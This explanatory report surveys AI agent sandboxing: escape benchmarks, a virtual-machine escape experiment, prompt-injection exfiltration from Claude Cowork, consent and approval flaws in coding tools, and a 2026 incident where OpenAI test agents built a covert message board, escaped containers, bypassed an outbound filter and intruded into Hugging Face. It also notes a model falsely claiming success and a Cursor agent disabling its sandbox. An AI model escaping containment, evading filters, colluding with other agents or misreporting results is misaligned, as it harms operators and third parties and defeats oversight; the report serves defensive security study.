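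Supervision can replace a sandbox only if the damage from a missed action is tolerable. Suppose a team's agents attempt 100 overeager actions a month and the classifier misses 17. If each takes an hour to undo, the team loses 17 hours, which may be less than the time needed to maintain a sandbox. If any one of the 17 could delete the only copy of a customer database, the same miss rate is unacceptable. The damage is tolerable for tasks such as editing public text with a full version history, or analysing public data on a computer that holds no private files or passwords. Many developers' laptops don't meet this standard because they hold keys and tokens.

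Relying on human approval alone also requires that requests be rare and important enough for people to read them properly. A weekly decision about whether to publish a new version of a program might meet this condition, but the evidence from the paid testers indicates that the frequent prompts in an ordinary coding session do not.

Safety sometimes has to depend mainly on supervision because the task itself requires dangerous access. An agent that repairs a live service must be able to change it, so a sandbox that blocked the change would prevent the repair. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure. The operator can also limit the damage from a mistake by giving the agent read-only access while it looks for the fault and allowing it to change the service only for the repair.

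## Whether containers and virtual machines hold against capable models

An operator can worry less about whether an agent will try to escape if the sandbox would hold anyway. Researchers have tested this by telling capable models to break out of containers and virtual machines. How often the models succeed depends partly on their skill and partly on whether the sandbox is carefully configured and its software is up to date.

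### How SandboxEscapeBench works

Marchand and colleagues based their advice against plain Docker isolation on SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Each test runs in a container inside a virtual machine. The researchers put a short text, called the flag, in a file on the virtual machine that the container should not be able to reach. The agent gets a command line inside the container, usually with administrator rights there, and succeeds if it reads the flag. The virtual machine serves as the container's host, so an agent that escapes the container is still isolated inside the virtual machine.

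The researchers planted a weakness in each of the 18 tasks. Four tasks concern orchestration, the software (such as Kubernetes) that starts and manages containers across many machines. Eight concern the container's settings or its runtime, and six concern the kernel. A security specialist rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5, and two other specialists who rated the tasks independently largely agreed. A professional who knows container escapes would need less than ten minutes for the easiest tasks and one to two hours for the hardest.

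The agent is told to escape but not which weakness is present. Only the exact text of the flag counts as success. This rule proved sensible, because DeepSeek-R1 wrongly reported success in 87% of the failed runs that the researchers checked for false claims.

### The first results

In the first round, nine models tried each task five times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per run. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both escaped every time at levels 1 and 2 and in 40% of runs at level 3. According to the paper's main text, neither solved any task at levels 4 or 5. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, succeeded in 18% of runs.

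Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Many runs cost only about $1, so repeated attempts are cheap. If a single attempt works 20% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn that finding no escapes at a small token budget does not rule out a weakness.

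The researchers also tested the models after telling them what the weakness was. This roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5 except at small token budgets. This suggests that finding the weakness is a large part of the difficulty for some models, and an attacker could reveal it to them through injected text.

The scores also reflect whether a model keeps trying. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but succeeded in only 27% of runs. It stopped before using up its tokens in 92% of its failures, and in almost half of all its runs it produced an apparent refusal, typically a request for proof of authorisation. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that the containers were too strong for it.

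While the researchers were developing the tasks, models found four unintended ways out. Two relied on default login details left on the virtual machine, and two on kernel flaws other than the planted ones. The researchers closed these routes. AISI regards such cases as a sign that gaps appear easily in containers, even when a security-conscious team sets them up.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the disputed 56%

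Within two months of publication, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with a limit of 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original limit. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once and succeeded in 76 of its 90 runs, or 84%. In the other 14 runs, it crashed the sandbox while trying to exploit a weakness and could not issue more commands. Crashes also accounted for 47% to 65% of the failures of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5.

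The researchers count a kernel crash as a failure because, in a real deployment, it would attract attention and stop the agent. An operator might still consider it harmful, since it stops any other work that depends on the same kernel. The 14 crashes also mean that Mythos Preview never failed by running out of ideas while the sandbox still worked.

The paper reports three different figures for Opus 4.5: 49% in the main results, 52% in the detailed results and 56% in the update. The first two are shares of runs, and may differ because errors interrupted 13 of the model's runs. The update also labels its 56% a share of runs, but it is probably the share of tasks that the model solved at least once, since the detailed results show ten such tasks out of 18. On that measure, the score rises from 56% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Mythos Preview. Measured by runs, it rises from about half to 84%. The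 detailed results also list two successes for Opus 4.5 in five attempts at one level 5 task, although the main text reports none.

The results show a clearer pattern when grouped by type of weakness than by difficulty. Eight tasks depend on misconfigurations, such as a container with excessive privileges. The other ten depend on software flaws published between 2016 and 2024, which an operator could have removed by updating. The table gives the average success rate for each group, based on the paper's results for each task.

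| Model | Token limit per run | Eight misconfigurations | Ten published flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 98% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 90% | 44% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 98% | 74% |

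The best models of 2025 could already escape from almost any misconfigured container in the test. The later gains were in escapes that used published flaws. The larger token limit probably explains part of these gains, but Mythos Preview did much better than three other models with the same limit.

None of this shows that a model can break out of a correctly configured, fully updated container, because no task required the agent to find an unknown flaw. The tests also ran without monitoring, which might have caught an attempt. Marchand and colleagues excluded attacks on hypervisors, so the results do not show whether the surrounding virtual machine would have withstood an attack.

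### Three kinds of flaw and their remedies

A **misconfiguration** is a setting that gives the code in a sandbox more access than it needs. Operators can fix it by removing the extra access and testing the result, but they cannot assume that a product's defaults are safe. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examined the default settings of five sandbox products on one server. One, Daytona, always started its containers in privileged mode, which switches off Docker's usual filter on system calls. Operators could restore that filter only by changing the product's source code. Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not try to escape from Daytona, but escaping a privileged container is one of the easiest tasks in SandboxEscapeBench, and GPT-5 and all the newer models succeeded every time.

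A **known flaw** is a published bug that usually has a fix. The remedy is to install the fix quickly, which depends on every supplier between the original developers and the operator. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that when researchers reported a flaw privately first, the developers of isolation software typically had a fix ready on the day the flaw became public. Products that include this software were often much slower to adopt new versions. In May 2026, the self-hosted version of E2B had used the same default release of Firecracker for 399 days. Another product, Arrakis, had not updated its isolation software since February 2025. An old version is dangerous only if it lacks a relevant fix, but an operator who updates the product may wrongly assume that everything inside it is up to date.

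An **unknown flaw** is one that the software's developers have not yet found. An operator can't remove it by choosing settings carefully or installing updates promptly, but can limit the risk by reducing the amount of code an agent can attack, putting a different kind of boundary behind the first, watching for attempted attacks, and keeping valuable data out of the sandbox. Developers can look for unknown flaws by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. Of the five products, only gVisor had continuous public fuzzing.

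A lack of published vulnerabilities can also mean that nobody has looked for them. Microsandbox uses the isolation software libkrun, which had none. But Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public fuzzing programme or academic study of libkrun, so they treated its safety as unmeasured.

### The virtual machine test that Schneier quoted

Schneier's warning about virtual machines is based on an experiment by one person at Trail of Bits. The tester asked GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape from the kind of sandbox they usually use, a QEMU virtual machine on a Linux host, and read a file on the host. The agent could do anything inside the virtual machine and had internet access.

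The program controlling the agent ran on the host and logged in to the virtual machine, because Dinaburg expected attempts to crash the virtual machine. This made cheating possible, but he could check the agent's final method afterwards. The test had three rounds, and after each of the first two he updated the software the agent had exploited.

| Round | State of the host's software | Flaws the agent used | Result |
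|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lacked a fix for a recently published flaw | One known flaw in the kernel | The host crashed after about an hour |
| 2 | All updates offered for that version of Linux | Two flaws in a networking library, both already fixed by its developers | Escape |
| 3 | Latest QEMU and networking library, with few features | Three unknown flaws and one that the kernel's developers had already fixed | Escape |

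Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but the agent did not complete the first one, and Marchand and colleagues would have scored that round as a failure. The tester thinks the agent would have succeeded with some more work. This is plausible because the agent had written its own attack for a flaw that had no public exploit.

In the second round, the host was still exposed even though it had every update offered for Debian 12, its version of Linux. Debian 12 had not yet included the fix for one of the two flaws. The library's developers had corrected the other without labelling it a security problem, so nobody had treated the correction as urgent. An operator can therefore install every available update and still run software with known flaws. Trail of Bits concludes that sandboxes for capable agents need a version of Linux that receives updates quickly.

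The agent worked with very little guidance for about 12 hours at a stretch and gave up on several approaches before finding one that worked. In the third round, it combined weaknesses in QEMU, the networking library and the kernel's KVM component. One of the QEMU flaws was in a feature that, according to a QEMU maintainer quoted in the comments on Schneier's post, only Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 need.

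This was a single series of attempts on one computer, so it cannot give a success rate. Some conditions favoured the agent. Debian 12 is an older release, and the tester had switched off the kernel's protections against processor flaws, although the agent could not reliably exploit this. The agent also downloaded code and research papers. "MW", another commenter on Schneier's post, doubts that it would have had much success without outside material. The experiment did not test this, and many useful agents need to download software. Still, one completed escape shows that an ordinary virtual machine will not always contain such a model.

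Additional restrictions did stop some attacks. The agent found a weakness in the host's printing software, but AppArmor, a Linux tool that limits which files each program can use, kept the agent from reaching the flag. The agent also found a flaw in QEMU's display code but could not use it because the virtual machine ran without a display.

### Whether a microVM would have held

Trail of Bits also tested the agent against Firecracker. The agent crashed the computer by exploiting kernel flaws that developers had already fixed, but it did not escape. The tester describes Firecracker as a substantially harder target and thinks the agent might have succeeded with more time.

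The flaws used in the third round suggest why Firecracker was harder to attack but not immune. Two of the four were in QEMU and the networking library, which Firecracker does not use, and the other two were in KVM, which it does use. A stripped-down microVM would have blocked that attack but would still have exposed some of the kernel code the attack used. The crash would also be serious for a cloud provider with hundreds of customers' microVMs on one server.

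Hosted platforms that run agents in microVMs, such as AgentCore and E2B in *Tide*'s account, are better protected than a typical developer's QEMU machine if they also keep the host kernel up to date. E2B does not publish its cloud service's Firecracker version, so its customers cannot check this.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov's measurements also suggest that products of the same general type can differ greatly. They checked 14 kernel features that attackers have used to escape or to gain administrator rights, and counted how many were reachable in each product. They also ran 28 checks for information that identifies the host.

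| Product | Type of isolation | Risky features reachable, of 14 | Host details leaked, of 28 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Userspace kernel | 5 | 2 |
| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 7 | 0 |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 11 | 0 |
| Daytona | Container | 11 | 10 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 12 | 1 |

Arrakis scores worse than the container on the first measure, partly because programs in its guest can start their own virtual machines, which exposes more code to attack. The leaks are a smaller problem, but they can help an attacker choose which flaw to exploit. Daytona, for instance, revealed the host's kernel version. A reachable feature does not necessarily contain an exploitable bug, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to combine their measurements into a ranking. They did not attempt live escapes using unpublished bugs, so their results show where an attack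 could start but not how far it would get.

A later paper, *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), is more pessimistic and argues that current isolation, including gVisor and Firecracker, is insufficient against agents. Most of the evidence it cites concerns containers and ordinary virtual machines. For gVisor, it cites published vulnerabilities in the networking code. These support caution, but they are weaker evidence than an agent breaking out would be.

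Anthropic reported in May 2026 that standard hypervisors and gVisor had held in its products. This report and the one from Trail of Bits can both be accurate, because they cover different conditions. Anthropic was describing ordinary use, where agents mostly try to do what users ask. Three months later, Trail of Bits told a model with specialist hacking skills to get out. Anthropic's desktop product also relies on hypervisors from Apple and Microsoft, so the flaws in QEMU and KVM do not apply to it. Anthropic's record is good evidence that standard isolation contains everyday mistakes, but it does not show that the same isolation would contain GPT 5.6-Cyber.

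### Reassessing the boundary for each model

In March 2026, AISI reported that no model had solved the hardest tasks in SandboxEscapeBench. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, later solved all of them, although the containers had not changed. An operator who had relied on the March results would have needed a stronger boundary before switching to the new model, even if every setting and version stayed the same.

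A boundary is therefore adequate only for models up to a measured level of ability, and an operator has to reconsider it whenever the model changes. A model's release date is not a reliable guide to its ability, as GPT-5.2's low score shows. A useful test would run the new model against the operator's actual configuration, with at least as many tokens as the agent will have in deployment. AISI also keeps a private set of tasks, so a model is less likely to do well because it has seen the answers.

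Operators should fix misconfigurations and known flaws even when the model is weak. Haiku 4.5 failed all ten tasks that involved published flaws, but an attacker could place a working exploit in a repository and get the agent to run it. The container must then withstand the attacker's skill as well as the model's.

A sandbox passing a test is less reassuring when the model can discover unknown flaws, because it might find one on the next attempt. Trail of Bits recommends treating such agents like an advanced persistent threat, a skilled attacker who keeps working on one target for a long time. The company also advises limiting how long an agent can run, which is supported by the fact that persistence was a large part of the agent's success.

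Airlock is meant to preserve some control after the first boundary fails. It places the agent in one virtual machine and the program that enforces the rules in another. The processor protects the memory of both, even from the host's operating system. All the agent's file and network requests go to the second machine, which checks them against the rules, adds any credentials they need and keeps a log. An agent that takes over its own machine, or even the host, should still be unable to change the rules or read the credentials.

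Abdollahi and colleagues built a prototype on a small development board. It slowed file access and short network messages by less than 15%, but cut network capacity by half or more. The protection depends on the processor, its built-in software and the second machine having no exploitable flaws. Abdollahi and colleagues do not report any attempt by a capable model to break it. The prototype runs only on Arm's technology, and a version for AMD or Intel processors would need those companies' cooperation.

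The abilities that make a model harder to contain can also help maintainers strengthen sandboxes by finding bugs before attackers do. Trail of Bits reported the previously unknown flaws that GPT 5.6-Cyber found, and developers have already fixed some of them. Operators benefit only once the fixes reach their own machines, and the second round of the virtual machine test showed that even a fully updated system may not have them yet.

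## Harm that passes through permitted paths

A sandbox with no exploitable flaw can still fail to contain an agent. Agents need some paths out of the sandbox to do useful work, and harm can pass through any path its builders allow. Lampson's program that hid a customer's data in a bill was an early example. With code-running agents, the permitted path usually takes one of five forms.

| Permitted path | What the design allows | How harm can follow |
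|---|---|---|
| Allowed destination | Connecting to an approved service | The agent sends data to an attacker's account on that service |
| Trusted software outside the sandbox | Writing files in the project folder | A program on the host runs what the agent wrote |
| Configuration read before consent | Loading a project's settings at start-up | The agent program acts on an attacker's settings before the user has agreed |
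| Persistent state | Saving notes, memories and files | A later session trusts text that an attacker planted |
| Granted credentials | Using an account | The agent deletes, pays or publishes with the user's authority |

### How Claude Cowork uploaded files to an attacker

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described how an attacker could steal a user's files through it. In the demonstration, the user connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents and gave it another document that contained hidden instructions. The instructions included the attacker's API key, a secret code that identifies a customer's account to Anthropic's servers. When the user asked for an analysis of the folder, Claude followed the instructions and uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account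 without asking the user to approve anything. The estimate contained financial figures and parts of social security numbers.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku for this demonstration. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injected instructions better, uploaded customer records in the same way.

Cowork's virtual machine blocked connections to almost every outside address, but it had to allow Anthropic's own, because the product cannot work without it. Anthropic explains that the proxy checked the destination of the upload, found it on the allowlist and let the request through. The proxy did not check whose key the request carried. If *A* is the allowlist, it permitted a request *r* whenever

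destination(*r*) ∈ *A*.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a proxy that intercepts traffic to its own address and applies a second condition:

key(*r*) = *k*,

where *k* is the token that Anthropic issued to that virtual machine for the session. A request with the attacker's key now fails, even though its destination is allowed. The new proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

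Anthropic put this check inside the virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish the upload from any other customer storing a file with a valid key. The request could be identified as coming from a Cowork session only inside the virtual machine. However, code that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to bypass a proxy running there, so the fix is more reliable against an agent that only follows injected instructions than against one that can also take over the machine.

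Anthropic already knew of the weakness. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger says he reported it in claude.ai's code environment on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as a model safety issue outside the scope of its disclosure programme. Five days later, it acknowledged that this was a mistake. Rehberger had suggested restricting the sandbox to the logged-in user's account, and Anthropic later did essentially that. Willison (2026) linked to PromptArmor's disclosure on 14 January, 81 days after Rehberger's report. Two days later, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic planned to update the virtual machine.

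The initial response treated the leak as a problem with the model's behaviour. Claude refused many of Rehberger's attempts, but he eventually found a version that worked, whereas a rule about accounts would have blocked them all.

### What an allowlist entry grants

Anthropic now suggests thinking of each allowlist entry as a grant of capabilities, because an attacker who controls the agent can use every function available at an allowed address. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. A short allowlist is not always safer than a long one, since a single code-hosting site where anyone can open an account may offer more ways to send data out than ten download servers that accept no uploads.

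Rehberger examined a default setting called "Package managers only", a name that might lead a user to think the agent could only download software. He suspected that other addresses on the allowlist allowed similar leaks. Anthropic could tie requests to a session token because it runs both the sandbox and the service. An operator who wants to allow another company's service needs a proxy that recognizes that service's accounts and functions, or has to do without it.

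The permitted destination can also be a public web page. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes how Elad Meged of Novee Security tested agents that respond to bug reports in public code repositories. In Anthropic's own repository, the agent's program approved a command because the command only read data, then published the output in the discussion thread by default. Each decision was reasonable alone, but together they exposed secrets. Anthropic fixed each leak Meged reported and paid him for it. By the final round, he recovered secrets through a channel that had survived every earlier fix and needed no connection to an attacker's server.

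Meged recommends checking again when something uses the agent's output. A command that only reads a file is harmless if the result stays in the sandbox, but not if a later step publishes it. The extra check requires someone to trace where all the agent's output goes, including output that other programs handle.

### Files that outside software trusts

A coding sandbox typically allows writes inside the project folder and protects the rest of the disk. But programs outside the sandbox also read the project folder, and some automatically run what they find there. An agent can therefore obey every file rule and still write something that later runs with the developer's full permissions.

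*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven case studies from the security company Pillar, covering Cursor, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Pillar's chief executive, Ziv Karliner, writes in an SC Media column that the company's team presented them at the 2026 Black Hat security conference.

| Pattern | Cases | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Software outside the sandbox runs or loads project files that the agent can change | Three in Cursor, one in Antigravity | Cursor fixed its three; Google downgraded the Antigravity report |
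| The agent can reach a privileged background service on the host | One, affecting Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Pillar lists it as fixed, with a published advisory |
| The tool approves a command by name and ignores what its options do | One in Codex | OpenAI fixed it and paid a bounty for a high-severity bug |
| The sandbox allows everything that is not on a list of prohibitions | One in Antigravity | Google downgraded the report |

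Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but considered the flaws hard to exploit, because an attacker would have to deceive the user or get them to trust a repository containing injected instructions. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google then moved on. Its reasoning is less convincing because coding agents normally read other people's repositories as part of their work. Pillar has an interest in the problem because it sells software that monitors these interactions between agents and other programs, but the vendors' fixes and advisories support most of its findings.

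Antigravity's list of prohibitions left an ordinary gap in the rules, which Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults would have helped to avoid. In the other cases, an operator has to work out which outside programs trust what the agent writes or requests. NVIDIA's mandatory controls include blocking writes to configuration files, wherever they are. It also recommends running the whole code editor, and everything it starts, inside the sandbox. These measures make some legitimate work harder, since an agent that can't change configuration files can't set up a project's automated tests without help. Cohen and colleagues suggest a lighter rule for such files, under which the user must explicitly approve any change to automation that runs on the host, but this again depends on the user's attention.

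### Settings that run before the user agrees

The agent program itself also reads project files. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that the security company Check Point found in Claude Code. All three let an attacker misuse a settings file in a repository, and Anthropic fixed them before Check Point published its findings.

One flaw involved hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, such as the start of a session. In Anthropic's account of a flaw of this kind, the hook ran before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder. In Check Point's test, the hook ran immediately after the researchers agreed to proceed. The question had suggested that Claude Code would ask again before running anything, so they had not knowingly agreed to the command. Anthropic introduced a clearer warning 36 days after the report.

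Check Point then found that a repository could approve its own connectors, and that their startup commands ran before the user could read the approval prompt. Anthropic took 19 days to ensure that no connector starts before the user approves it.

The third flaw let a repository redirect Claude Code's traffic to an attacker's server. The program sent requests containing the user's API key before the user had answered. With that key, an attacker could reach files shared by the user's team. After 61 days, Anthropic fixed the flaw by making the program send nothing until the user agrees. A sandbox around the agent's shell commands would not have prevented this leak, because the agent program itself sent the key.

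Other coding tools have similar problems. For example, a project's settings can influence Codex before the user types anything (Maher, 2026, *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust*).

The fixes to Claude Code rely heavily on a prompt that asks users whether they trust a project folder. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft cited this prompt when they declined reports from the company Forever Security. Forever had found that a file in a malicious project could read the rest of the disk through the tools' built-in browsers. Its researcher Gal Weizman says the prompt gives no protection because the tools are unusable in an untrusted folder, so everyone clicks "Trust". That is an overstatement, since a suspicious developer can refuse. But a developer who wants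 help with a project's code has not necessarily agreed to let the project read her SSH keys.

### Approved, then changed

Consent can also become outdated. In a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw, something changes after a system checks it but before the system acts on it.

Suppose a developer reads a ten-line clean-up script and approves the command that runs it. Before the script starts, a program that the agent launched earlier rewrites the file. The approval covered the command, which names the file but not its contents, so the same command now runs the new version. Both steps were permitted, since the program was allowed to write in the project folder and the developer had approved the command.

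To prevent this, the agent program can save a copy of the script when it asks for approval and run only that copy. Sandlock's supervisor does the same with network addresses. The agent program can instead compare the file with the approved version immediately before running it, and ask again if they differ. This produces more prompts when files change often, and it works only if nothing can change the file between the comparison and the run.

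Warnings and monitoring are less reliable. Rashidi's survey describes a 66-task study in which researchers rewrote the agents' prompts, monitored for changes, and merged the check and the action into one tool. With all three measures in place, 8% of runs were still vulnerable to a change between the check and the action, down from 12%. Another study in the survey found the same weakness in ten open-source web-browsing agents, since a page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

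A remote tool runs on someone else's server, so its owner can also change it after the user approves it. Anthropic keeps reviewing the tools in its own directory and advises people to try others on fake data first, but a trial can't detect changes made later.

Sometimes the user approves one action and the tool performs another. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* describes a flaw that the security company Wiz found in six coding assistants. A link in the project had a harmless name but led to a sensitive file elsewhere. Claude identified the real target in its reasoning, but the approval prompt showed only an edit to the project settings. Another assistant, Windsurf, changed the file before displaying the accept and reject buttons, so rejecting could only undo the change.

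Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw critical or high-severity and fixed it. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit, although current versions of Claude Code do check where links lead. Wiz has the better argument, because a person cannot meaningfully approve a change that the prompt does not show.

### What carries over to later sessions

Injected text can survive the deletion of a sandbox, and it can also pass from one stage of a job to the next. Meged found this in Codex workflows whose stages share one workspace. The sandbox protected a list of paths, but one stage could write a file elsewhere that the next stage could treat as trusted. An attacker who influences an early stage with few permissions might therefore be able to use the greater permissions of a later one.

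Several agents working together can have the same problem. A main agent may trust a helper's summary of a web page more than the page itself, even though an attacker who wrote the page may also have influenced the summary.

An operator can start every session from a clean copy, but then the agent loses useful notes along with any malicious ones. Anthropic expects scanning saved text at the start of each session to become more common. Scanning preserves the useful notes but will miss some attacks.

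### Accounts the agent is allowed to use

Execution sandboxes do not stop an agent from misusing a mailbox, repository or cloud account it was authorised to use. The email assistant, for example, could forward a contract without leaving its microVM. Cohen and Fogel (2026) argue in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* that a company's cloud credentials are hardly safer in a microVM than in a container.

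AI Productivity's *Three Studies, One Conclusion* summarises an experiment in which twenty researchers spent two weeks attacking agents that had email and chat accounts, files and a command line. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners. They also disclosed social security numbers, bank details and medical data when the researchers slightly reworded their requests. The experiment shows that an attacker may need only to write to the agent, though it does not measure how often agents fail in normal use, because the researchers were trying to cause failures.

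Such misuse is also hard to detect afterwards. Anthropic notes that when injected text leads an agent to send data out through a tool, the log records only a successful, authorised request. *Our Week of Sandbox Escapes Had Seven Real World Examples* (Karliner, 2026) compares agents to insiders because they work with access the organisation gave them.

In his SC Media column, Karliner gives the example of an agent that reconciles invoices. Its job may include reading financial records and proposing corrections. Changing a supplier's bank details or making a payment should require separate authorisation, even if the agent concludes that doing so would resolve a discrepancy.

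### Remedies and their costs

**Narrow, short-lived credentials.** The invoice agent could receive a token that lets it read only one month's records and expires when the job ends. The narrow permission limits the harm during the job, and the expiry prevents later use. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that grants permissions for one part of a task and withdraws them when that part is finished. However, someone must work out which permissions each job needs, and some services offer only broad ones. A long job may also fail if its token expires too soon.

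**Read-only access.** An agent that can only read the accounts cannot make a payment or delete a record, but it can still leak what it reads. A person or another program also has to apply every correction, which uses up some of the time the agent saves.

**Confirmation outside the agent.** The payment service can hold each payment until a person confirms it on a page showing the actual recipient and amount. The agent then can't approve the payment or change what the person sees. This matters because agents sometimes remove controls they can reach. In Forever's test of Cursor, when the sandbox blocked a command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the attacker's page had told it to. The user still had to approve the command, but could do so with a single keypress. Cursor has since fixed the flaw.

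Asking for confirmation slows the work and can cause approval fatigue, so it works best for a few serious actions. Fixed rules can handle some of the rest. Rashidi reports that a system called the Open Agent Passport checks each tool call against a policy before it runs. In its developers' tests, a strict policy cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0%. This result depends on nobody compromising the checking program, and a strict policy will also block any legitimate action its author forgot to allow.

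The work can be split between two models so that the one that reads untrusted text cannot act. For example, a model with no access to tools could read suppliers' messages and pass on only the invoice number, date and amount to a second model, which can act but would never see the original text. An attacker could still falsify the amount but would have no field in which to request a change of bank details. This design requires an additional model call and loses anything that does not fit the fields, such as a supplier's explanation of a discount. Adding a free-text field would let injected instructions through again.

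**Monitoring for unusual behaviour.** Rashidi also describes Agent-Sentry, which compares an agent's actions with those in earlier legitimate runs. It stopped 94.3% of successful injections in two benchmarks and allowed 95.1% of benign runs. At those rates, if one run in a thousand contained a successful injection, the monitor would probably catch it but would also stop about 49 legitimate runs. Someone would have to review all the stopped runs to find the attack.

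## Sandbox failures at AI laboratories in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past several controls to reach the internet through the server that supplied their software packages, which they were allowed to contact, and broke into Hugging Face. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations from test environments that should have been offline but had an open internet connection.

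### How OpenAI meant to contain its agents

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent must attack a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. In its first disclosure, OpenAI said the agents had network access only to install packages, through a server OpenAI hosted. The server ran Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog. OpenAI's later technical report gives the reasons for each part of this design, and each part depended on an assumption.

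| Part of the design | Purpose | What had to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A separate container for each run | Keep the agents apart and away from OpenAI's other systems | The agents shared nothing through which they could communicate |
| One shared package server | Let agents install software without contacting the public internet | The server would fetch packages and nothing else |
| Production safeguards switched off | Measure the models' full hacking ability | The environment would hold without them |

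The first two assumptions conflicted because all the agents shared the server. OpenAI had also given many of them the same server credentials, which let them write files as well as download packages. The server had its own internet connection, so an agent that could control the server's requests could reach the internet.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had "tested and validated" this sandbox. The tests evidently did not reveal what a determined agent could do with the package server.

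### Warnings from May to early July

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files on the internet. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to make the package server fetch the files, but it failed and left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note on the server asking whether anyone had it. Other agents soon found such notes and began to leave their own, using the server as a message board. They did not need to exploit a flaw, because their credentials already let them write to the server, which lacked a control to separate its users from one another.

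By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. This was the sighting that Green criticised. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

A month later, agents used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator access to the server. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected them scanning the internal network. Responders correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the evaluation did not need to stop, and no rule required anyone to act on this kind of finding.

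The agents' heavy use brought the server down late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw, which they reported to JFrog on 6 July. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI had repaired the server but kept the design, in which isolated agents shared a service that was connected to the internet.

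### The escape and the intrusion

The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and just after midnight on 8 July an agent reached the public internet through it. Later that day, agents restarted the message board by writing messages in folder names. This took only the permissions needed to install a package, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

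On 9 July, two agents independently broke out of their containers and gained full control of the surrounding virtual machines. The second agent tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound filter blocked it. It then got around the filter by exploiting the package server, which it was permitted to access.

The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined exposed credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

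Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that an AI system for sorting security signals flagged the attack. By the time of publication, the company had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and begun replacing credentials, but it did not yet know whose agents were responsible. It found no tampering with public models or datasets. The attack had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

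Hugging Face wanted to use commercial models to analyse the attack, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It used an openly available model on its own computers instead.

### Detection on 19 and 20 July

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. OpenAI's list of key events includes no alert between 5 July and 19 July, although agents had been reaching the internet since 8 July. OpenAI monitored the chains of thought (written reasoning) of many of its models, but it did not run those monitors on these evaluations.

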